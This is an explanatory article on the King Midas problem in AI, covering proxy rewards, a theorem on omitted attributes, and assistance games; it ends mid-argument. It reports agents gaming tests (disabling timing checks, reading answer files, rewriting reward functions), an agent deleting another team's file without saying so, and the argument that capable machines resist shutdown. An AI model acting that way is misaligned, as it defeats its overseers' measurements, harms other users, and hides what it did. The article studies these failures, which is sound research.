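# Goal Uncertainty and Inverse Reward Design as Responses to the King Midas Problem

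## The King Midas problem

The King Midas problem is the harm that results when a capable system pursues a stated objective that omits or misstates what people want. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers named it after the Greek myth, and they worry about it more as machines become more capable. One response is to build systems that are unsure what their objective is and learn it from people. Inverse reward design, a formal method from 2017, takes this approach by treating the objective a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants.

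The best-known telling of the myth is in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (trans. Brookes More, 1922). Midas, king of Phrygia, took in Silenus, the lost foster-father of the god Bacchus, and brought him home. Bacchus let the king choose a reward, and Midas asked that whatever he touched should turn to gold. He turned a twig, a stone and an apple to gold, but then his bread, his meat and the wine in his mouth turned too. Starving, he begged to lose the gift, and Bacchus sent him to wash it off at the source of a river. Nathaniel Hawthorne's 1852 version added the daughter who turns to gold. Aristotle knew a version in which Midas starved to death.

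The modern warning goes back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) does not mention Midas but uses other tales in which magic carries out instructions literally. In one, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. In another, "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also gave practical examples. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules for victory may win on points even though the country is lost.

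Wiener's warning was about machines whose action is too fast and irrevocable for people to interfere with, a condition that later quotations often shorten. People who use such a machine, he wrote, need to be certain that the purpose they gave it is the one they truly want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Speed was his main worry. The draughts-playing programs of his day could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, and he saw no reason to expect human understanding to keep pace.

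Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, brought Midas into the discussion. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) described a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. He likened this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." In an interview two years later, he called it "the old King Midas problem" (Conn, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*).

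*AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an excerpt published on 5 December 2026 from the AI researcher Toby Walsh's book *God AI*, applies the phrase to a badly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI. This slightly widens the group of people who could cause the problem, because Wiener had in mind whoever builds or programs the machine, whereas anyone can type a prompt.

### A robot told to reach a target quickly

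One small example can explain most of the technical vocabulary. A designer wants a wheeled robot in a garden to reach a target quickly. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the robot's square and the condition of everything else in the garden. An *action* is a move the robot can make, such as one square north. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or course of events, and the robot's software looks for the policy that maximizes the total. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, writes the reward function as R(s, a, s′), the reward for passing from state s to state s′ by action a. The designer sets the reward at −1 for every step and +20 for reaching the target.

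Adding the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, gives a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

A flower bed lies on the straight line to the target. Crossing it takes 6 steps, but the soil is soft, and with probability 0.2 the wheels sink and the crossing takes 16. The gravel path round the bed always takes 10. The *expected value* of a plan is the average of its possible totals, each weighted by its probability:

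- Flower bed: 0.8 × (20 − 6) + 0.2 × (20 − 16) = 12
- Gravel path: 20 − 10 = 10

So the robot drives through the flowers. The designer forgot to mention them, though she would have given up 8 points to keep them intact. Her *true objective*, which is what she wants whether or not anyone can write it down, scores the route through the flower bed 12 − 8 = 4 and the path 10. The rule she wrote is a *proxy reward*, and a robot that treats the proxy as the true objective is a *literal optimiser*.

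Probabilities can describe what the designer wants as well as the state of the soil. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.5, the *prior*, that she cares about the flowers. The observer then sees her walk round the bed, which 90% of people who care about flowers would do, and 30% of those who do not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a *posterior* of (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. A literal optimiser does not make this calculation, because it treats its reward function as settled.

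### The standard model of AI

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the usual arrangement the "standard model" of AI: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." A route planner receives a goal and a cost for each stretch of road. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of reward. This arrangement is much older than AI and is common in other fields. Control theorists minimise a cost, statisticians minimise an expected loss and economists maximise utility, and in each case the objective is supplied from outside. From the 1980s, AI researchers took uncertainty about the world seriously but still assumed that the machine knows its objective perfectly.

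Specifying a fixed reward works very well for games. In backgammon, the reward is zero until the last move and then a number between −192 and +192 for the result, which covers everything a player wants from the game as a game. Russell objects that designers have used the same approach in the real world, where they have very little chance of writing down everything that matters. He says the standard model makes loss of control "almost inevitable". He bases this claim on an argument about incentives and incomplete lists of what matters, with no measured rate to support it, and how much harm an incomplete list does also depends on other things.

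### Three conditions

The King Midas problem arises only when a system's stated objective is wrong or incomplete, the system is competent enough to achieve that objective or get a long way toward it, and nobody can stop or correct the system in time.

Russell sometimes says that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. He derives Wiener's other condition, that people fail to intervene, from the machine's competence. He argues that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would take steps to avoid being switched off. If he is right, people have less chance of correcting a machine as it becomes more capable. Human correction is still a separate safeguard for systems of moderate ability, so failure to intervene belongs in the definition.

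Take away the faulty objective and competence is simply welcome, as in backgammon.

An incompetent agent may still fail, but its failures are of an ordinary kind. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. In some of these puzzles, the agent's score measures exactly what the designers care about. In one of them, which tests whether an agent copes with a changed layout, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged about −34 where roughly 40 was possible. In one run, it moved up while still beneath a lava square because it had wrongly worked out that it was in line with the safe gap, a mistake that a better objective would not have prevented.

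Correcting a mistake in time limits the loss. An owner who checks his bottle warehouse every Friday has a week's surplus to sell off, not six months'. The two endings of the myth differ on this point, since Ovid's Bacchus takes the gift back and Aristotle's Midas dies of the same wish. The time available for correction depends on what is at stake. The surplus bottles can wait until Friday, but saving the flowers requires a correction before the wheels reach them.

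### Failures that look similar

A system can learn a goal other than the one its designers rewarded, which is usually called *goal misgeneralisation*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the definition by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong ...". "Out-of-distribution" here means in conditions unlike those it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

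*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent learned to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and left the chests alone. If its designers had rewarded it for collecting keys, the same behaviour would have been a King Midas case. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the written reward function, because the agent's behaviour is the same in both. If the function gives a high reward for the unwanted behaviour, the designers wrote the wrong rule. If it gives none, the fault is in the agent's learning.

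Tampering with the reward signal is a different problem, in which the system interferes with whatever computes or delivers the reward. This can happen even when the reward function is perfect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in less than one per cent of trials, in an artificial set-up, but further training against gaming did not remove it.

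Tampering can be hard to distinguish from the King Midas problem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* mentions an agent that was rewarded for having few *visibly* unwatered tomatoes, and that put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The objective was at fault, because it covered only visible tomatoes and the agent did not alter it. If the objective had covered all dry tomatoes, and the bucket had only made the sensor miscount them, this would be tampering.

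Some users want to cause harm. Russell's example is a "Dr. Evil" who deploys a dangerous system on purpose. On a smaller scale, a man who dislikes his neighbour's flowers might give the garden robot the same reward function the designer did, −1 per step and +20 for arriving, because he knows the straight path crosses the flower bed. The robot ruins the flowers in both cases, but this man wanted it to. A robot that was better at inferring his wishes would do more damage.

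### Gamed measures and side effects

The King Midas problem commonly takes two forms. In *reward hacking*, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it, a system improves the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement, and uses "specification gaming" more broadly for following an instruction literally but missing its purpose. Suppose the garden robot's designer, hoping to encourage progress, adds a reward of +3 for every arrival at a checkpoint halfway along the path. Each time the robot steps off the checkpoint and back on, it loses 2 points and gains 3. With no time limit, it earns the most by repeating this forever and never reaching the target.

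Çağatan and Zhao saw something close to this. Their Boat Race puzzle rewards an agent for entering arrow squares on a circuit, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini settled into stepping on and off a single arrow. This hack did poorly even on the proxy reward, where GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 against 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model that completed the laps. GPT-5-mini also did worse on the hidden score that tracks what the designers want (12.66 against 48.42). The two scores differ more clearly in their version of the tomato puzzle, where GPT-5-mini received a reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of only 3.41.

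The prompts in these tests did not state the task, which accounts for part of the problem. When Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what the reasoning model scored without that instruction. Training smaller models on the received reward raised that reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that most of them hacked more often as tasks grew harder. Instructions to follow the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

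In a *negative side effect*, the robot reaches the target as its designer hoped, without any trick, but damages something the reward function does not mention, such as the flowers. The obvious repair is to add a penalty for that damage, but *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) relays a list of ways this can go wrong. The designer may get the weight wrong. If she sets the penalty at 1 instead of 8, the route through the flower bed still scores 11 to the path's 10, and the robot still takes it. She may penalise a stand-in for the damage, such as red patches in the camera image, which a robot can avoid by crossing after dark. Or she may make the penalty too narrow, protecting the front bed but not the back one.

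If the designer leaves the flowers out of the reward function, whether the robot tramples them depends on where they grow. A bed behind the robot is safe, because trampling it would take extra steps and earn no reward. Russell's 2014 remark was similarly qualified, saying that neglected variables "often" go to extremes. Later work turned the remark into a theorem that gives conditions under which leaving something out systematically causes harm.

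## Why leaving something out of an objective does harm

An optimiser damages things its objective ignores when they use resources it could put towards that objective. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for gold and assigns workers who can either mine or farm. Moving a worker from farming to mining adds gold and loses no reward, so the robot keeps moving workers until nobody farms. This is an example of the problem Russell described in 2014, in which neglected variables go to extreme values.

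Russell's remark fits other cases less well. If hungry miners dig less, the robot will keep enough farmers to feed the miners, though perhaps nobody else. If mines and farms draw on different workers, the robot has no reason to touch the farms. The kind of target matters too. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that the remark is probably true when a system pushes a variable to an unusual value, but doubts it when the system only has to bring its variables to plausible values. A factory with an order for 100 widgets can stop at 100. An order to keep output as steady as possible is riskier, as the post's title suggests, because a system can always use more resources to remove a little more variation.

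### Gold and food

A king can have any mix of gold and food that adds up to 100. His true utility is ln(gold) + ln(food). Doubling either good adds 0.69, so an extra unit of a good is worth most when that good is scarce. The proxy reward he writes down is the amount of gold. His robot starts at 20 gold and 80 food and turns food into gold.

| Gold (proxy reward) | Food | True utility |
|---|---|---|
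| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 30 | 70 | 7.65 |
| 40 | 60 | 7.78 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The first 30 units of extra gold make the king better off, and the next 30 undo the whole gain. After that he is worse off than when he started, and his utility falls without limit as food nears zero. The proxy reward rises throughout. One more unit of gold changes his utility by roughly 1/gold − 1/food, which is +0.04 at the start, zero at 50/50 and −0.99 at 99/1, so each unit past 50/50 does more harm than the one before.

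If the king checks on the robot at 30, 40 and 50 gold, he finds himself better off each time. The gains shrink from 0.27 to 0.13 to 0.04, but to notice this he would have to measure his utility, and if he could do that, he would have given the robot that measure instead of gold. He has only seen that more gold has always gone with a better life. He also picked gold because he was short of it, and a proxy picked for that reason will usually do well at first. He therefore learns very little from a successful trial about whether to leave the robot running.

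### The theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that this pattern is much more general. In their model, a state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute of the world that a person cares about, and she always prefers more of each. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C increases with every attribute, so lowering one always makes room to raise another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The proxy reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot changes the state bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. The model includes no other assumption about how the robot works.

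Their first result is that if the state settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above that value, the robot could increase its proxy reward by lowering that attribute slightly to raise one that the proxy includes, so the state would not yet have settled.

The king can still benefit when food falls to its floor, if the floor is high enough. If a law requires him to keep at least 40 units of food, the robot stops at 60 gold and 40 food, and he is better off than at the start (7.78 against 7.38). With a legal minimum of 10, he ends at 6.80 and would have been better off without the robot.

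The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, where u can be any level, however low. First, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction gives a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, the floor of some ignored attribute must be low enough, and how low depends on u. The theorem holds for every choice of proxy attributes that leaves at least one out.

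The king's case shows how the proof works. For u = 7, the mixes that give him a utility of at least 7 contain between about 12.5 and 87.5 units of gold. Because this range is closed and bounded, it has a maximum, 87.5. The robot can exceed that maximum by giving up a little more food, provided that food can fall below 12.5. A robot that maximizes gold must therefore end up past 87.5, where the king's utility is below 7. The same argument works for u = 4 or u = −4, with a higher maximum each time.

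Compactness is necessary as well as sufficient. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without it, a robot could increase some proxy as far as possible while true utility keeps returning to a tolerable level. Suppose the king regarded gold and food as interchangeable, with a utility of gold + food. Every mix would then score 100, and turning all his food into gold would do him no harm.

Few people feel that way about food, and diminishing returns are enough to make the set compact in a wide class of cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained from a little more of the attribute divided by how much of the constraint that uses up. They require that each sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as its attribute grows. They also require that utility and the constraint are sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and that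 each extra unit of an attribute uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint. The king's sensitivity to gold is 1/gold, which falls toward zero as required.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they reward only revenue and engagement. True utility rose, levelled off and then fell, ending below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes were rewarded. These curves were calculated and do not come from a real platform's data.

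The theorem describes what happens in the limit, without specifying how long it takes. A weak optimiser, or one that stops early, may never leave the stretch where everybody gains. The theorem also assumes that lowering any attribute allows the others to be raised, which is false for the hungry miners. Within these restrictions it is a strong result, because it shows that a designer cannot avoid the problem by choosing the right few things to measure.

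### Two remedies in the same model

One remedy is for the robot to leave unchanged everything the proxy omits. If it does, and the proxy scores the other attributes as the person would, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But the robot may then be unable to improve anything. The king's food would have to stay at 80, so his gold would stay at 20. If he had started with 20 gold, 60 food and 20 units of idle capacity, the robot could have used the idle capacity to reach 40 gold, raising his utility from 7.09 to 7.78. In practice, the greater difficulty is that the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

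The other remedy is regular human review. At fixed intervals, the person looks at the state and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Review alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of food for a tiny amount of gold before the first inspection. The best policy against such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an attribute missing from the proxy only to get more of those included. If the proxy then contains the J attributes to which the person is most sensitive at that moment, small increases in the proxy raise her true utility. She can repeat these small improvements, changing the proxy as her sensitivities change, until her J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

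For the king, that point is 50/50. He can stop the robot there if he reviews after every 10 units, but if he reviews after every 70, he will first look when there are already 90 gold and 10 food. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, which was Wiener's worry in 1960, and does not hinder them from changing its objective. Combining the two remedies brings the world to the best possible state, but it needs the demanding assumptions of both.

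### How often current models game their measures

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers train today's coding agents on tasks from real software repositories and reward them for passing a set of tests. These tests are an incomplete proxy because they can check that the code works, but usually not whether the agent worked out the solution or found it somewhere.

Agents often exploit what an objective leaves out. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The model reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, and on one task it did so in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. In a task that called for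 very fast code, o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR's staff confirmed cases by manually checking runs that had odd scores or that another model had flagged, and they think they may have missed many.

Studies from 2026 found cheating in many more models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the basic prompt, all but one model cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer file from the testing system. The models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated.

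Cheating at these rates can make a test of ability almost meaningless. METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate for this model was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

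Models seem to cheat more often on harder problems. Gui built an environment that could not leak the answer, and nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the underlying storage, then the rest of the file system. Other agents' behaviour also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

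A model that cheats on a test can also do damage outside it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

Some newer models cheat far less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, lists cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The test has 25 scenarios, each repeated five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

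These percentages are hard to compare across tests, and *EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling them. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. On another benchmark, still in development, it cheated about 30% of the time, according to peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one developer's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

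### Not knowing and not pursuing

Some systems that game a measure cannot know what people intended. METR gives the example of an older program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and went in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant the game to be played. This is a true King Midas case, as are many of the failures that Çağatan and Zhao observed in grid puzzles whose prompts do not state the task. Ignorance can also look like good behaviour in these puzzles. In one about interrupting the agent, a model earned a high hidden score only because it had misunderstood the environment.

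Rogero describes a Midas-like mistake that OpenAI made in training. To give its models a "Nerdy" persona, the company trained them with a reward model, and nobody noticed that it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, and the habit grew.

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report this. The instruction left out the other team, as the garden robot's reward left out the flowers. This case is harder to classify because whether the agent lacked knowledge depends on what it could see about who was using the file.

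Omissions like these may cause ordinary users more trouble than AI agents gaming tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier labelled 43.4% of the complaints as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking. The complaints are unverified, and one complaint can have several labels.

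Ignorance of the user's intention explains much less of o3's behaviour. After o3 produced the plan for the fast-code task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted, so part of its behaviour may have come from misjudging what the user wanted. A correct answer afterwards also shows only that the model can recognise a cheat, not that it recognised the cheat when choosing it.

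### Whether understanding solves the problem

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people want, so a modern assistant correctly fills in many unstated conditions that designers don't have to list. If a king asked one for gold, it would take into account that he also needed to eat. This supports much of the objection that the King Midas problem belongs to an earlier kind of machine.

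METR tested whether clear instructions would stop o3 from cheating on one task, running each prompt 20 times. The model planned to reward-hack in 16 runs with the original prompt, 16 when told not to cheat, 14 when told not to reward-hack, and 19 when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences may be chance, but the instructions clearly did not solve the problem, which suggests that misunderstanding is not the whole cause of cheating.

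Kouremetis had more success with a prompt that listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, which cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the original cheating may therefore have happened because the original prompt did not make clear that searching the web was forbidden. The remaining cheating is harder to excuse, since eight models still passed tasks by cheating despite an explicit ban. Vaid's agents also mostly copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

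Telling a model that its behaviour is being measured can also change how often it takes shortcuts. peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. That line contained no information about what the task's author wanted, so the model probably had that information already. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the other environments.

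A model can understand an intention without having been trained to act on it. It learns what people mean largely from text, but its habits as an agent depend heavily on what earned reward in training. Gui thinks models learned to search for leaked answers as a shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides similar evidence, though from only one family of models. It measured an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which the user's instructions conflicted with the preferences of the program grading o3's work. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

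The King Midas problem has therefore partly moved from the user's request to the developer's reward. A developer who rewards an agent for passing tests has left out the condition that it should pass them without cheating, and training can produce a model that has information about this condition but does not act on it. More information about what people want will help a system that fails because it lacks that information, but not one that already has it, unless training also gives the system an incentive to use it.

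The low rates for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that better training is possible. But METR warns against penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. That objective is also incomplete, because it leaves out cheating that the monitor can't see, and OpenAI has found that models trained this way sometimes cheat in subtler ways. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring function and then fixing them.

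## The argument for an AI that is unsure of its objective

A remedy for the King Midas problem has to give a system information about what people want and also a reason to act on it. Russell's proposal is to make the satisfaction of human preferences the machine's only aim, without telling the machine in advance what those preferences are. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), rejects the usual definition of an intelligent machine as one whose actions are likely to achieve its own objectives. He wants machines whose actions are likely to achieve ours, and he gives their designers three principles:

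1. The machine has a single objective, to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

These principles are not meant as rules to program into a machine. In *Human Compatible*, "preferences" cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" covers any choice between options. The machine must also assign some probability, perhaps a tiny one, to every logically possible preference. In his 2022 essay, Russell counts commands, requests, permissions, inaction and the artifacts people make as behaviour. A reward function is one such artifact, and inverse reward design uses it as evidence.

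Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) traces the proposal to 2014, when Russell was riding the Paris metro to a choir rehearsal and it struck him that the purpose of AI was the overall quality of human experience. He did not know how a machine could find out what that required. A few months later he connected the question with *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method he had developed in 1998. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour.

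### The argument in steps

1. Nobody can write down, completely and correctly, what people want from a capable machine in the real world.
2. A capable machine that is certain of a wrong objective will resist correction, because correction would lower its expected reward.
3. A machine that aims at what people want, and is unsure what that is, expects to do better with information from people.
4. Such a machine will therefore ask, allow people to correct it, and act cautiously where it does not know.

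Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine, gives an everyday example of the difficulty in step 1. People will say that a self-driving car should avoid collisions. But a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often been stuck behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

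Language models encode knowledge of people's unstated wishes, which is an objection to step 1. Russell accepts that the standard model would work, as a special case of his own, if designers could specify an objective completely and correctly. Step 2 depends on how capable the machine is. A backgammon program is certain of its objective but doesn't resist anyone, because it can only move pieces.

Most of the later objections concern step 3. People make mistakes, mislead, and sometimes know less than the machine, so the information they provide may do harm. A machine whose prior rules out the truth can draw the wrong conclusion from good information, and one that has learned all it expects to learn gains nothing from more. Step 3 also assumes that people have a true objective for the machine to learn. Step 4 is weakest in its claim about caution, since a machine can be very unsure and still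 take risks. The whole argument applies only to machines that aim at what people want, and developers may not know how to build one.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already put the central idea into mathematics. They defined a game for two players, a human and a robot, which Russell now calls an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

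- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible objectives, each labelled by a parameter θ
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s, θ), the prior over starting states and objectives, which both players know
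- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's action. Both players' policies can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the human's can also depend on θ. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ).

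In the garden, θ could be the number of points the designer loses if the robot crushes her flowers, either 0 or 8, with a prior of 0.5 on each. The robot loses whatever she loses, so it has a reason to find out which number is right and she has a reason to help it, even though the game includes no separate reward for learning or teaching. She might walk round the flower bed even when she is in a hurry, because she knows the robot is watching. According to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the game's original name included the word "cooperative" because of this incentive to behave informatively.

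Economists study the similar problem of how an employer can get an employee to work in her interest. The employee has interests of his own, so she has to design his pay carefully. The robot in an assistance game has no interests of its own, and the only obstacle is that it does not know the human's interests.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games in general, where each player may have a long private history, but it is still hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and no longer had to assume a rational human. In the larger games they could then solve, the human's best policy included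 teaching, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

Russell says that, under certain assumptions about the prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people. But the solution assumes that both players can settle on their policies before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody could program a real person and a robot to follow such a plan.

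The model also makes communication look easier than it is. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution might have the human send θ to the robot, after which both could run ordinary reinforcement learning on a known reward. Real people cannot list everything they care about, which is why step 1 holds. An assistance game is a useful model of them only if it limits what the human can say.

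### Why copying people is not enough

A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer that she wants coffee. If it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, which doesn't help her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is easy to solve by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising *her* reward, so that it tries to get coffee for her.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies a harder problem in the assumption that the human behaves as if the robot were not there. The quickest way to make coffee is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where she keeps the spare coffee, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not account for such explanations and questions, because it treats the human's actions as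 the efficient pursuit of her goal.

In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that expects her to teach will conclude that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each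 whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid where some squares were worth more than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then acted alone on the reward function it had inferred. When the simulated human was only trying to score well, it went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that square's location. When it was teaching, it also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, teaching gave better results on every measure, even though the robot inferred rewards as if the human were trying to score well. Real people may teach less skilfully than the simulated human, whose algorithm took into account how the robot learns.

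### When uncertainty makes no difference

Goal uncertainty changes what a machine does only if the machine can still learn something about the goal. Russell's whole argument depends on this condition, though he mentions it briefly.

Let b(θ) be the robot's probability for each possible objective. A plan's expected reward is the average, weighted by b, of what the plan would earn under each θ. If b will never change, the robot can average the reward functions first and evaluate the plan afterwards, and it will get the same answer:

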